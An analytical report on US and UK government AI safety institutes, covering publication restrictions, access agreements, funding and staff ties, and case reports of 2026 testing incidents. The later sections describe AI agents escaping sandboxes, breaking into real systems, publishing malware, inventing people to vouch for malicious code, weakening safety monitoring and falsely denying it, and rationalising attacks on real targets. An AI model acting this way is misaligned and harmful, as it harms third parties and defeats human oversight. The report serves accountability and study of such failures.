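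In a June 30 letter, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let CAISI publish where possible. His office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) reproduces the letter. He praised the centre for publicizing flaws in DeepSeek's models so that American businesses could avoid them. On August 13, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick why the centre had been unable to publish assessments. On November 8, the Associated Press reported in a story carried by ABC News that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

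Yet CAISI kept publishing reports. It finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8 and released it on July 17, according to its summary (CAISI, 2026). The Kimi K3 assessment followed six days later. Khanna quotes the Kimi K3 assessment in his letter, a few lines from where he asks why the centre couldn't publish. A later item on NIST's list covers GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in mid-August.

After that, the centre turned to publishing guidance. In October it and two security agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which advises developers on what to do when AI agents break out of their limits. One of its ten recommendations is to share information publicly. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) introduced the draft guide to uplift studies on November 24, two weeks after the AP story.

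The accounts are compatible if the halt was partial. The AP's statement is too broad if taken literally, because the centre published model assessments in July and guidance in October. But by early December NIST's list showed no model assessment later than the GLM-5.3 item, and none since June with an American model as its subject. Outsiders know of the June instruction only through press reports, so they can't tell whether it exempted Chinese models from the start or officials relaxed it after Budd's letter.

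The June instruction can't explain the whole imbalance either, because the centre's published assessments were already about Chinese models in 2025, when the administration, in its AI Action Plan, told the centre to evaluate them. The instruction did make it less likely that the centre would later publish reports on American models.

In 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The report on GLM-5.2 has no such section, although the Action Plan called for one. Khanna (2026) complained that this left a gap in what the government knew about Chinese AI. The omission does not fit the trade-policy charge, because officials who wanted only to discredit Chinese products would have kept the section. They may have dropped it for diplomatic reasons, or the centre may have decided that it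 was not good at judging political narratives, but there is no public evidence for either explanation.

Partial publication can mislead readers even if every report is accurate. Suppose CAISI finds a serious weakness in one American model and one Chinese model, and officials let it publish only the second. A reader who counted the published faults would conclude that Chinese models were more dangerous. Milgrom's sceptical buyer can treat a salesman's silence as bad news only because the salesman is free to speak. The reader could infer nothing from CAISI's silence about the American model, because CAISI would be silent whatever it had found.

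### Executive Order 14409 and the secret framework

The reported halt came in the same month as Executive Order 14409, which gave other agencies work that some officials thought CAISI was already doing. The order directs the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the NSA and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks. CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations.

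The NSA director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. The results determine which models fall under the order's voluntary 30-day access period, reportedly 90 days in an earlier draft. The trusted partners who receive a model next can use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

The US administration finished its voluntary AI testing framework weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into real companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House withheld the document, the measures it uses and the date on which companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the records and obtained 132 pages in September. The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that these revealed the framework "very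 partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

There are reasonable arguments for secrecy. Criminals could use detailed results to choose which model to steal or which weaknesses to try, and Budd accepts in the letter that foreign theft and tampering are real risks. A published test also stops working once models have trained on it. Publishing the threshold could encourage developers to keep a model's measured ability just below it, much as Gujarat's auditors reported soot levels just below the legal limit.

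These are good reasons to hide the test questions and perhaps the threshold, but weaker reasons to hide whether the government tested a model and what it broadly concluded. UK AISI published success rates for Mythos Preview without revealing a method of attack. Four days before Moonshot planned to let anyone download Kimi K3, the American government helped announce that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. A similar summary about an American model that stays on its maker's servers would help attackers less, since the maker can still add safeguards or block users.

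The Federation of American Scientists accepts that the tests should stay classified but objects to the NSA director serving as both standard-setter and judge. It also complains that the order gives no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a rejected company cannot tell whether the decision was fair.

The federation proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models, with the security agencies still making the final decision. It compares this to FedRAMP, in which outside assessors check cloud services before federal agencies use them. The centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts, which should limit the cost and delay. NIST would write public criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA.

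This would give the government a second technical opinion, which would help if the NSA made an honest mistake. It would help less if officials wanted to hide a result, because the assessors' reports would be secret too. Outsiders would benefit only if someone also required the agencies to publish at least a list of the models they had tested and a short verdict on each.

Independence from AI companies therefore does not guarantee publication. No developer can order CAISSI to withhold a finding, but the US government can. UK AISI is part of a ministry, so a British minister could presumably do the same, and its publishing record partly reflects ministers' willingness to let it publish. Joint work by two governments gives some protection. UK AISI lists the Kimi K3 assessment among its own publications, so the US government could not have removed it from public view by taking down the American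 copy. Tests that CAISSI runs alone on American models lack this protection because no second institute publishes them.

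## Records of access, funding and staff

A government institute's findings depend on what companies let its testers see, how long the testers have and how many there are. Outsiders can check some of this from access agreements, budgets and staff careers, though companies publish much less about their own testers than governments do about theirs.

### Levels of access

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. If she asks through the public interface and the model refuses, she learns that the safeguards blocked her questions, but not what information the model could provide without them. If the company gives her access to a pre-release version, it still has time to fix whatever she finds, though it may also change the model after her tests. A version with the safeguards removed answers all her questions, so she can measure how much the model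 would help someone who had found a way around its refusals.

Other kinds of access let an outside evaluator do more than ask the model questions. With access to the model's parameters and internal calculations, she can look for the causes of an odd answer. Training records show which data and methods the company used. She can also interview the people who built the model about what went wrong along the way. An outsider would have needed records or interviews to learn that Google had accidentally penalized a model's reasoning.

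Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, illustrate why training records matter. GPT-4 impressed people by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. But a public web page collects TikZ drawings of animals, and if GPT-4 had trained on many pages like it, the drawing was less of an achievement. A safety tester has the same doubt when a model solves a virology problem. They also point out that a company could gain by giving testers a cautious version of a model and selling customers a more compliant one. Giving each version an arbitrary identifying number would help testers rule this out without having to reveal anything else about the model.

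Companies have reasons to refuse deeper kinds of access. Anyone who stole a model's parameters would have the model, and competitors would like to know how a company trained it. Testers also want to keep their questions secret, as UK AISI does. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs information that the other wants to hide. They argue that current arrangements neglect the testers' privacy.

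The table compares the judges on access and on the resources they have to use it.

| Record | State laboratory, testing its own model | Internal safety team | UK AISI and CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Early version | Yes | Yes | If the company agrees |
| Safeguards removed | Yes | Yes | Often |
| Model internals | Yes | Yes | For open models; no general right for closed ones |
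| Training records | Yes | Yes | What the company chooses to share |
| Staff interviews | Yes | Yes | If the company agrees |
| Time before release | All of development | All of development | One to two weeks for UK AISI's lightest round |
| Legal power to demand access | None needed | None needed | None |
| Yearly budget | No separate public figure for safety tests | No separate public figure | £66 million (UK AISI), $10 million plus a loan (CAISSI) |
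| Staff | No separate public figure | About 16 at OpenAI in 2024, by one estimate | Over 100 technical staff (UK AISI), under a third of UK AISI's total (CAISSI) |
| Who pays the testers | The builder, with state backing | The developer | Taxpayers |

For the two builders, "yes" means only that the institution holds the material, which a director or chief executive can still keep from the testers. When the Shanghai laboratory tests other developers' models, it works mostly with publicly available material.

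The entries for the institutes rest on brief public descriptions. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards and the agreements allow classified testing. It does not mention model internals, training records or interviews. The AI Security Institute says its work with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches", a phrase that could cover anything from a conversation to a set of training logs.

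### From reluctance to agreements

At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a non-binding agreement to let partner governments test models before release, according to Tech Monitor. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not yet given the British institute this access, though Google DeepMind was a partial exception. That August the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and by the end of the year the two institutes had jointly tested new models from both companies before release.

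On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of American developers with agreements to five. NIST said CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It also said CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions, so the terms of access depend on the administration as well as the companies.

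It is harder to establish which companies cooperate with the British institute. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a parliamentary question from January about whether the institute had tested the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had Google's Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on such tests.

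He was more forthcoming on July 8, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He told MPs that the institute had evaluated all the recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that no other country outside the United States had such access. He did not mention xAI or Meta. A public list of companies that had refused access would let outsiders count the refusal against them, without compromising the secrecy of the tests.

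Agreements also include little detail on how much time testers get. METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025 and about four weeks with GPT-5 that summer. In 2026 some outside testers complained that they now had days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits.

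Government institutes also face short deadlines. At the July hearing Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, said that UK AISI had been unable to verify that the final configuration of GPT-5.5 was effective. He added that it had only interim results for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from a compressed testing window. Narayan disputed that the institute had been unable to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail. Both could be right, because an institute can fully test a model's capabilities and still run out of time to check the safeguards that customers will encounter.

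### Permission or legal power

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls UK AISI highly effective but says that its way of working has been under threat, because it relies on companies' goodwill. Government institutes share this dependence with private evaluators. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that private evaluators have to stay on companies' "good side."

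Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. The office can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, or if it suspects a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

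But the Act doesn't require developers to submit models for official testing before release. The AI Office therefore has a right to access models already on the market, while UK AISI gets access earlier but only with developers' permission. The European law is consistent with Narayan's claim that no country outside the United States has statutory pre-deployment access.

In 2024 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said he would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which would have given it some independence from ministers. Neither had happened by May 13, 2026, when the King's Speech set out the government's programme for the new session without an AI bill (Jones, 2026). British regulators mostly check compliance after release. When a parliamentary committee asked Narayan in February which of them could block an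 AI system before release, his only example was a data law that sets conditions for automated decisions (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026).

Pressure for a law grew over the summer. On July 13 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, called for a dedicated AI regulator. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the proposed regulator could compel access for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when it found harm. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's approach, including the lack of statutory powers for model access, of independent verification of safety claims and of the power to stop a model.

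The government was unconvinced. Narayan told MPs in July that he did not rule out a law, but that Britain had won its access through technical skill and any change should be judged by whether it kept that access. In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further and rejected a law requiring independent tests because acting alone could cut Britain off from technology developed abroad, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

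His worry has some basis, since Meta withheld some models from the EU in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation, and Britain is a much smaller market. But a narrow duty to lend models for testing would burden companies far less than the AI Act does, and companies that already lend them would lose little. His argument is stronger against a power to block releases, because a company might then prefer not to offer its model in Britain.

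Another objection, from the Tony Blair Institute, is that UK AISI should not become a regulator because that would threaten its standing as a trusted, independent technical body. This doesn't rule out the Ada Lovelace Institute's plan, in which a separate regulator could demand the access and UK AISI could keep doing the tests. Companies might still become less candid with testers whose findings could lead to a ban, as the theory of combined roles predicts. A law would also have to define whether a required test covers only the underlying model or also an agent with tools, passwords and a network connection, a question eWeek raises in *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

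A British statute would not protect Britain from US government restrictions on access to AI models. After the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models cut off users in allied countries, the University of Surrey published a paper advising governments to negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such an agreement might be more useful to UK AISI than a legal power to compel US companies, because the US government could forbid them to comply.

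### Money, staff and pay

UK AISI has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to a publicly funded computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. Its American counterpart is far smaller, though closer to most of the companies it tests. ABC News puts the American body's yearly allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of the British figure. Transformer counted about $15 million for 2026, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, and found that the British institute had almost six times the money and more than three times the staff.

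The difference may show in their work. Transformer found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none discovered by CAISI, its American counterpart. CAISI may have reported its findings in private, since it does some of its testing in classified settings. But it has a sixth of UK AISI's funding, so it probably found less. A bill before Congress in the summer of 2026 would have raised CAISI's funding to $20 million and established its role in law. Lawmakers had also drafted a broader bill with $100 million for CAISI but had not yet introduced it.

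Company safety teams almost certainly have more computing power than either institute, but outsiders can't tell how much of it goes to looking for dangers. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received it. OpenAI disbanded the team that month. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left the company, told Fortune that the staff working on the long-term safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. These figures are his own estimate, are more than two years old, and leave out people who worked on more immediate risks.

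State laboratories' spending on judging their own work is no easier to measure. The Shanghai laboratory does so much besides testing that even its total budget would not show how much goes to this.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institutes pay less than the companies, but they credit UK AISI with attracting top technical talent anyway. UK AISI has advertised most of its technical jobs at between £65,000 and £145,000. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, to lead its work on dangerous capabilities, at $555,000 a year plus shares. Excluding shares, that is nearly three times the top of the British range, but it was one senior post and ordinary testers earn less.

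Low government pay has mixed effects on the independence of those who test models. Someone who accepts a large pay cut to work for the government probably cares about the work, which is reassuring. But she can multiply her salary by later joining a company whose models she has tested, so she might hesitate to antagonize it.

### Careers, shares and company money

Many of the institutes' senior staff came from the companies. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, led the governance team at OpenAI. According to the institute, its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead OpenAI's alignment work. Henry de Zoete, who became director of UK AISI in August 2026, is a former government adviser and technology founder,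 according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

People also move from the institutes to industry. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic later that year. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British one, is founding an AI startup in San Francisco, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Not everyone who leaves goes to industry. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* announced that UK AISI's strategy principal would run the foundation from October 2026. A count of where the institutes' former staff went would measure the temptation better than these individual cases, but nobody has published one.

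Shares are the most direct financial stake, and companies commonly give them to staff, including those who test for safety. Companies can also use shares to keep people quiet after they leave. In May 2024 Vox revealed that, under OpenAI's exit documents, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the terms and said it had never cancelled anyone's shares. But while the terms were in place, a safety tester who planned to speak out after resigning stood to lose a great deal.

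Governments have rules against this kind of stake. US law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, with some exemptions. In 2023 the British government chose the investor Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce that became UK AISI, which he now chairs. It said he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models. But most testers' financial declarations are not public, so outsiders have to trust that officials enforce the rules.

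Companies help fund one of UK AISI's programmes, the Alignment Project, which gives grants to outside researchers who study alignment. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the fund at over £27 million in February 2026, with £5.6 million, about a fifth, coming from OpenAI. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also back it, as do several governments and charities. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Amazon and Anthropic would supply computing power.

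The Alignment Project's advisers include a research scientist at Google DeepMind and Zico Kolter, whom Transformer identified as a member of OpenAI's board. The government's announcement of OpenAI's contribution and the project's website both list Kolter only as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. His distinguished research makes him an obvious choice as an adviser, but readers of an announcement about OpenAI's money would have wanted to know about the board seat.

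These records contain no evidence that the fund pays for UK AISI's model tests, and losing the OpenAI contribution would not affect the institute's £66 million. The risk is less direct. Staff who run the project need to stay on good terms with companies that their colleagues are testing, and academics who depend on its grants are among the people best qualified to criticize the institute and those companies.

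The British government also wants things from the companies. It signed a memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025 about using AI in public services. It signed another with OpenAI that July, covering public services, possible investment in infrastructure and sharing technical information with UK AISI. Narayan, who answers for the institute in Parliament, told MPs that one of the first things he did in the job was negotiate for 100,000 advanced AI chips for Britain. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, took paid advisory posts with Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025 and said he would give the money to charity.

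In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The maximum value of one contract equals 20 years of CAISI's regular budget.

### Who runs CAISSI

The American centre had two directors in 2026 and lost both within about three months. In April the administration chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and then removed him. Transformer says he was removed four days into his tenure and that people attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House realized only after choosing Burns that he had worked at Anthropic. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) gives a milder account, in which Burns was still in the hiring process when the Commerce Department decided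 to "move in a different direction".

The rejection of a former Anthropic employee looks more like a political judgment about one company than a general policy on industry ties. Avoiding a conflict of interest would be a respectable reason for it, but a rule against such conflicts would have made it hard to keep Christiano, who came from OpenAI and had been a trustee of the body that helps choose Anthropic's board. The two cases are not identical, because his post is less prominent than the director's.

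Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks (*Scoop*, 2026). Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as the centre's acting director. The centre still had no permanent head in November, when ABC News carried the report that its officials had been asked to answer informally to a White House office.

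An informal line of authority is harder to check than a formal one. If the commerce secretary orders the centre to change a report, the order may leave a document that Congress or a court can request, but a phone call from the White House may leave no record. An acting director with another full-time job is also poorly placed to resist such a call.

The British institute has a clearer chain of command, though MPs have had some trouble arranging a meeting with it. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete in September that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to the committee's request to meet, and had then offered a date when Parliament was in recess.

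### Exposure to capture and evidence of it

These ties expose the institutes to capture, but no public record shows that a company's money, a former employer or a future job changed a verdict. Better evidence would be a draft that became milder after a company read it, or a pattern of gentler reports on companies with closer ties. Jiang and colleagues could look for that pattern in bond ratings because two agencies had rated the same bonds for years. The institutes have published too few comparable reports on the leading companies' models for a similar comparison.

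The limited evidence points mildly the other way. CEPA says that UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Before GPT-5's release, it found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all. The article's author holds a fellowship sponsored by Google, one of the companies that UK AISI tests, but the finding about OpenAI is specific. But private reports like these are a limited test of independence, because a company benefits from learning about a fault it can still fix.

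Defenders of hiring from the companies reply that the institutes could hardly find the expertise elsewhere, because most of the few people who have it learned it at these companies. CEPA adds that recruiting from DeepMind and other leading laboratories helped UK AISI gain the companies' trust and access to their models. Without those hires, the institute might have been more detached from the companies but unable to learn much about their models.

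The reply is convincing about expertise but less so about trust. Companies may trust a former colleague because she is competent and can keep a secret, or because she shares their view of which risks matter. The inspectors in Lake Charles had also worked on oil platforms and understood them well. An institute could keep most of the benefit while barring new recruits from testing their former employer's models for a year or two and making departing staff wait before joining a company they had tested. Both rules would deter some applicants, and CAISSI, which has the smaller staff, would find them harder to adopt.

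## Case reports of what happened when tests found trouble

A judge's ties to a company matter most when a test goes badly, because an honest report then harms someone's interests. Several tests went badly in 2026, and in some of them AI agents attacked the computers of people who had nothing to do with the test. The companies and institutes involved had to decide how much to disclose, how soon and to whom.

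### OpenAI holds back a model

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after its own researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press, 2026). It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour. The Wall Street Journal, which had the story first, also reported that the model showed more deception.

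OpenAI gave up early sales by delaying an agent that persisted too far, even though customers want persistence. The delay was short, though, with GPT-6.2 Astra coming out in November. OpenAI confirmed the decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and only after the Journal had learned of it, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have explained the delay unprompted.

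The public couldn't check the result because the model never went on sale. The closest outside evidence comes from UK AISI, which reported the same day that the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. That makes Jain's account easier to believe, since the two versions presumably share much of their training. But OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra on the market.

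OpenAI had also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* links the pause to an internal research model that escaped a restricted training environment on September 20, and says the kill switch failed. Beaumont and KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connects it with agents that had visited government websites in unauthorized ways. Both incidents may have contributed. The pause was OpenAI's second in three months. In August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) had reported a pause after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it.

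OpenAI was short of computing capacity when it paused frontier training for eleven days. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on September 11 that heavy use of Astra had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. If OpenAI could use the idle training machines to serve paying customers, the pause cost it less than its length suggests. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had already talked to staff about a joint pause with rival companies, after resignations and public warnings from former researchers.

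OpenAI is the main source for what changed afterwards. In November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company said that frontier training now ran without live internet access and that a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. On September 28, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it had argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those that nuclear and aviation companies make. A safety case reviewed only by OpenAI's staff would still be a self-evaluation.

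### Late news for the people affected

OpenAI was much slower to tell the Australian government about a breach. In June 2026 one of its agents got into a data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not hear of it until September, Information Age reported in November. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Before September, officials had no reason to check what the agent had seen or to close the gap it had used.

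The dates alone don't show whether OpenAI kept quiet or was slow to notice. A company that discovers a June breach in September and reports it that week has poor monitoring. If it discovers the breach in June but waits until September to report it, the problem is candour, which better monitoring won't fix. Outsiders need to know when the company found each incident and when it told the people affected.

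Anthropic has faced a similar complaint. On October 9 it disclosed that, during a test, a Claude model had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), an article on a small website that covers such incidents.

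The Medicare delay contrasts with OpenAI's openness elsewhere. Fortune counted 19 cases of misbehaving agents that the company had published by October 16, most of them from May or June. On October 20, ABC News reported two newer ones, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that this might be harmless over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. Publishing these two cases probably took more candour than publishing a break-in, because no outside victim could have disclosed them first.

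### Anthropic's four intrusions

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed its worst incidents, three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. An outside partner had built the tests. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

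Some of the damage was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 confused its fictional target with a real company of a similar name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped once it recognized they were real. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected.

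Anthropic's scan missed a fourth case, an intrusion in January 2026. Staff found it in August while assembling transcripts for an outside review by METR, a non-profit evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. It published the fourth case on September 9, eight months after it happened.

In the same assessment, Anthropic changed its explanation to one that reflected worse on the company. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures and said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward that belief. When its researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident, without the surrounding context, the copies were much more likely than the original to read them as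 signs of a real system.

Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims in July about what the models believed, and that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Anyone who read only the July report would still think the models had made an honest mistake.

Some of the September assessment suited Anthropic. The company pointed out that the filters on its public model, Fable 5, would have blocked the three main intrusions, and it cited the incidents to support a coordinated slowdown, which it already favoured. But outsiders can check part of the account, because Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript. It also gave METR an initial eight weeks to investigate, with access to employees who may share confidential information.

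### The British test of July 2026

UK AISI had its own incident in July 2026, which both the institute and Anthropic investigated. The institute had designed the test and Anthropic had built the model, so each would look better if the fault lay in the other's work.

The institute was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them in 122 runs. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They later found that agents had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run.

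In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an unrelated project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It then invented people to vouch for the code. A human maintainer rejected the code, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

UK AISI informed GitHub, worked with it to notify the users involved, and published an account on August 4, a week after the alert. AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledges the institute's own part in what happened. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters, as was standard in its cyber tests. It had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, so behaviour that began on July 25 went unnoticed until July 28. Some of the instructions also misled the model into treating the task as unsolvable within the rules. The institute admits that it was too slow to revisit its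 earlier judgment that the risk of open internet access was acceptable.

The institute had some warning. According to its list of publications, an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name by April and inferred the identity of a human operator. On July 21, four days before the trouble started, the institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The August report nevertheless describes UK AISI as "a capable organisation with strong safety practices". It would be better for someone outside the institute to make that judgment.

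The institute lost no sales, but its results from such tests may now understate what the models can do. According to Bot Mutiny, it has committed to running these tests without internet access until it has stronger controls. It had allowed the access so that a model could do whatever a skilled human attacker could.

The institute does not seem to have lost the companies' cooperation, though a developer might have hesitated to lend a model without safeguards to testers who had let one attack strangers. For its follow-up study, the institute tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI with their cyber filters off and their full written reasoning visible.

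### Two accounts of one incident

Anthropic's first response stressed the testing, saying that the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable agents safely (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). By October 23, when both organisations published detailed findings, Anthropic was calling it "a serious failure of alignment" (Constantin, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, 2026). Its later account of the July intrusions was also harsher on its own model than its first.

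UK AISI published a post, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), and a longer paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Both teams replayed the incident with a simulated internet, changed the model's inputs and checked whether it still attacked.

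| | UK AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code | Early, middle and late in the attack |
| Early replays | None in the main experiment | Began the attack in 83%; in 13% after researchers added a thought about harm to real people |
| Later replays | Attacked in every sample, even with 16 added facts or hints that the target was real | Stopped by itself in 2%; in 5% when the transcript showed that the developers were real |
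| Proposed explanation | "Motivated reasoning" | "Momentum" |
| Why newer models attack less | Better alignment or greater awareness of being tested | Better training may have contributed |

The results are more consistent with each other than the two explanations suggest. UK AISI began its replays after Mythos 5 had already settled on the attack, and Anthropic also found that hardly anything stopped the model at that point. Anthropic's encouraging figure of 13% comes from early replays in which researchers wrote the concern into the model's reasoning, so it shows that the model could hold back if it thought of the harm in time, but not that it would have thought of the harm on its own.

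The institute's most striking result is that Mythos 5 acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but went on attacking when it resumed the task. The model acknowledged this increasingly often as Järviniemi and colleagues added evidence that the maintainer was real, and after about four additions it did so more often than not. Even after the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

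They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and they suspect motivated reasoning because every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. An honest but confused reasoner would presumably have made some mistakes in the other direction.

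An investigator needs training records to find out why the model reasons this way. Anthropic has those records, but the institute did not. Anthropic had searched them after its own intrusions and found no single root cause, though adding more alignment exercises to training seemed to reduce the bias.

The two organisations agree on the main facts, including that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in 9 of its 43 runs. But UK AISI said in August that no agent had attacked the institute's own systems. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic found that in six of the other eight runs Mythos 5 had repeatedly tried to guess the password of the evaluation computer. Both statements can be true if that computer was part of the sandbox and the institute did not count it as its own, but a reader of the August report would not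 have expected the password guessing.

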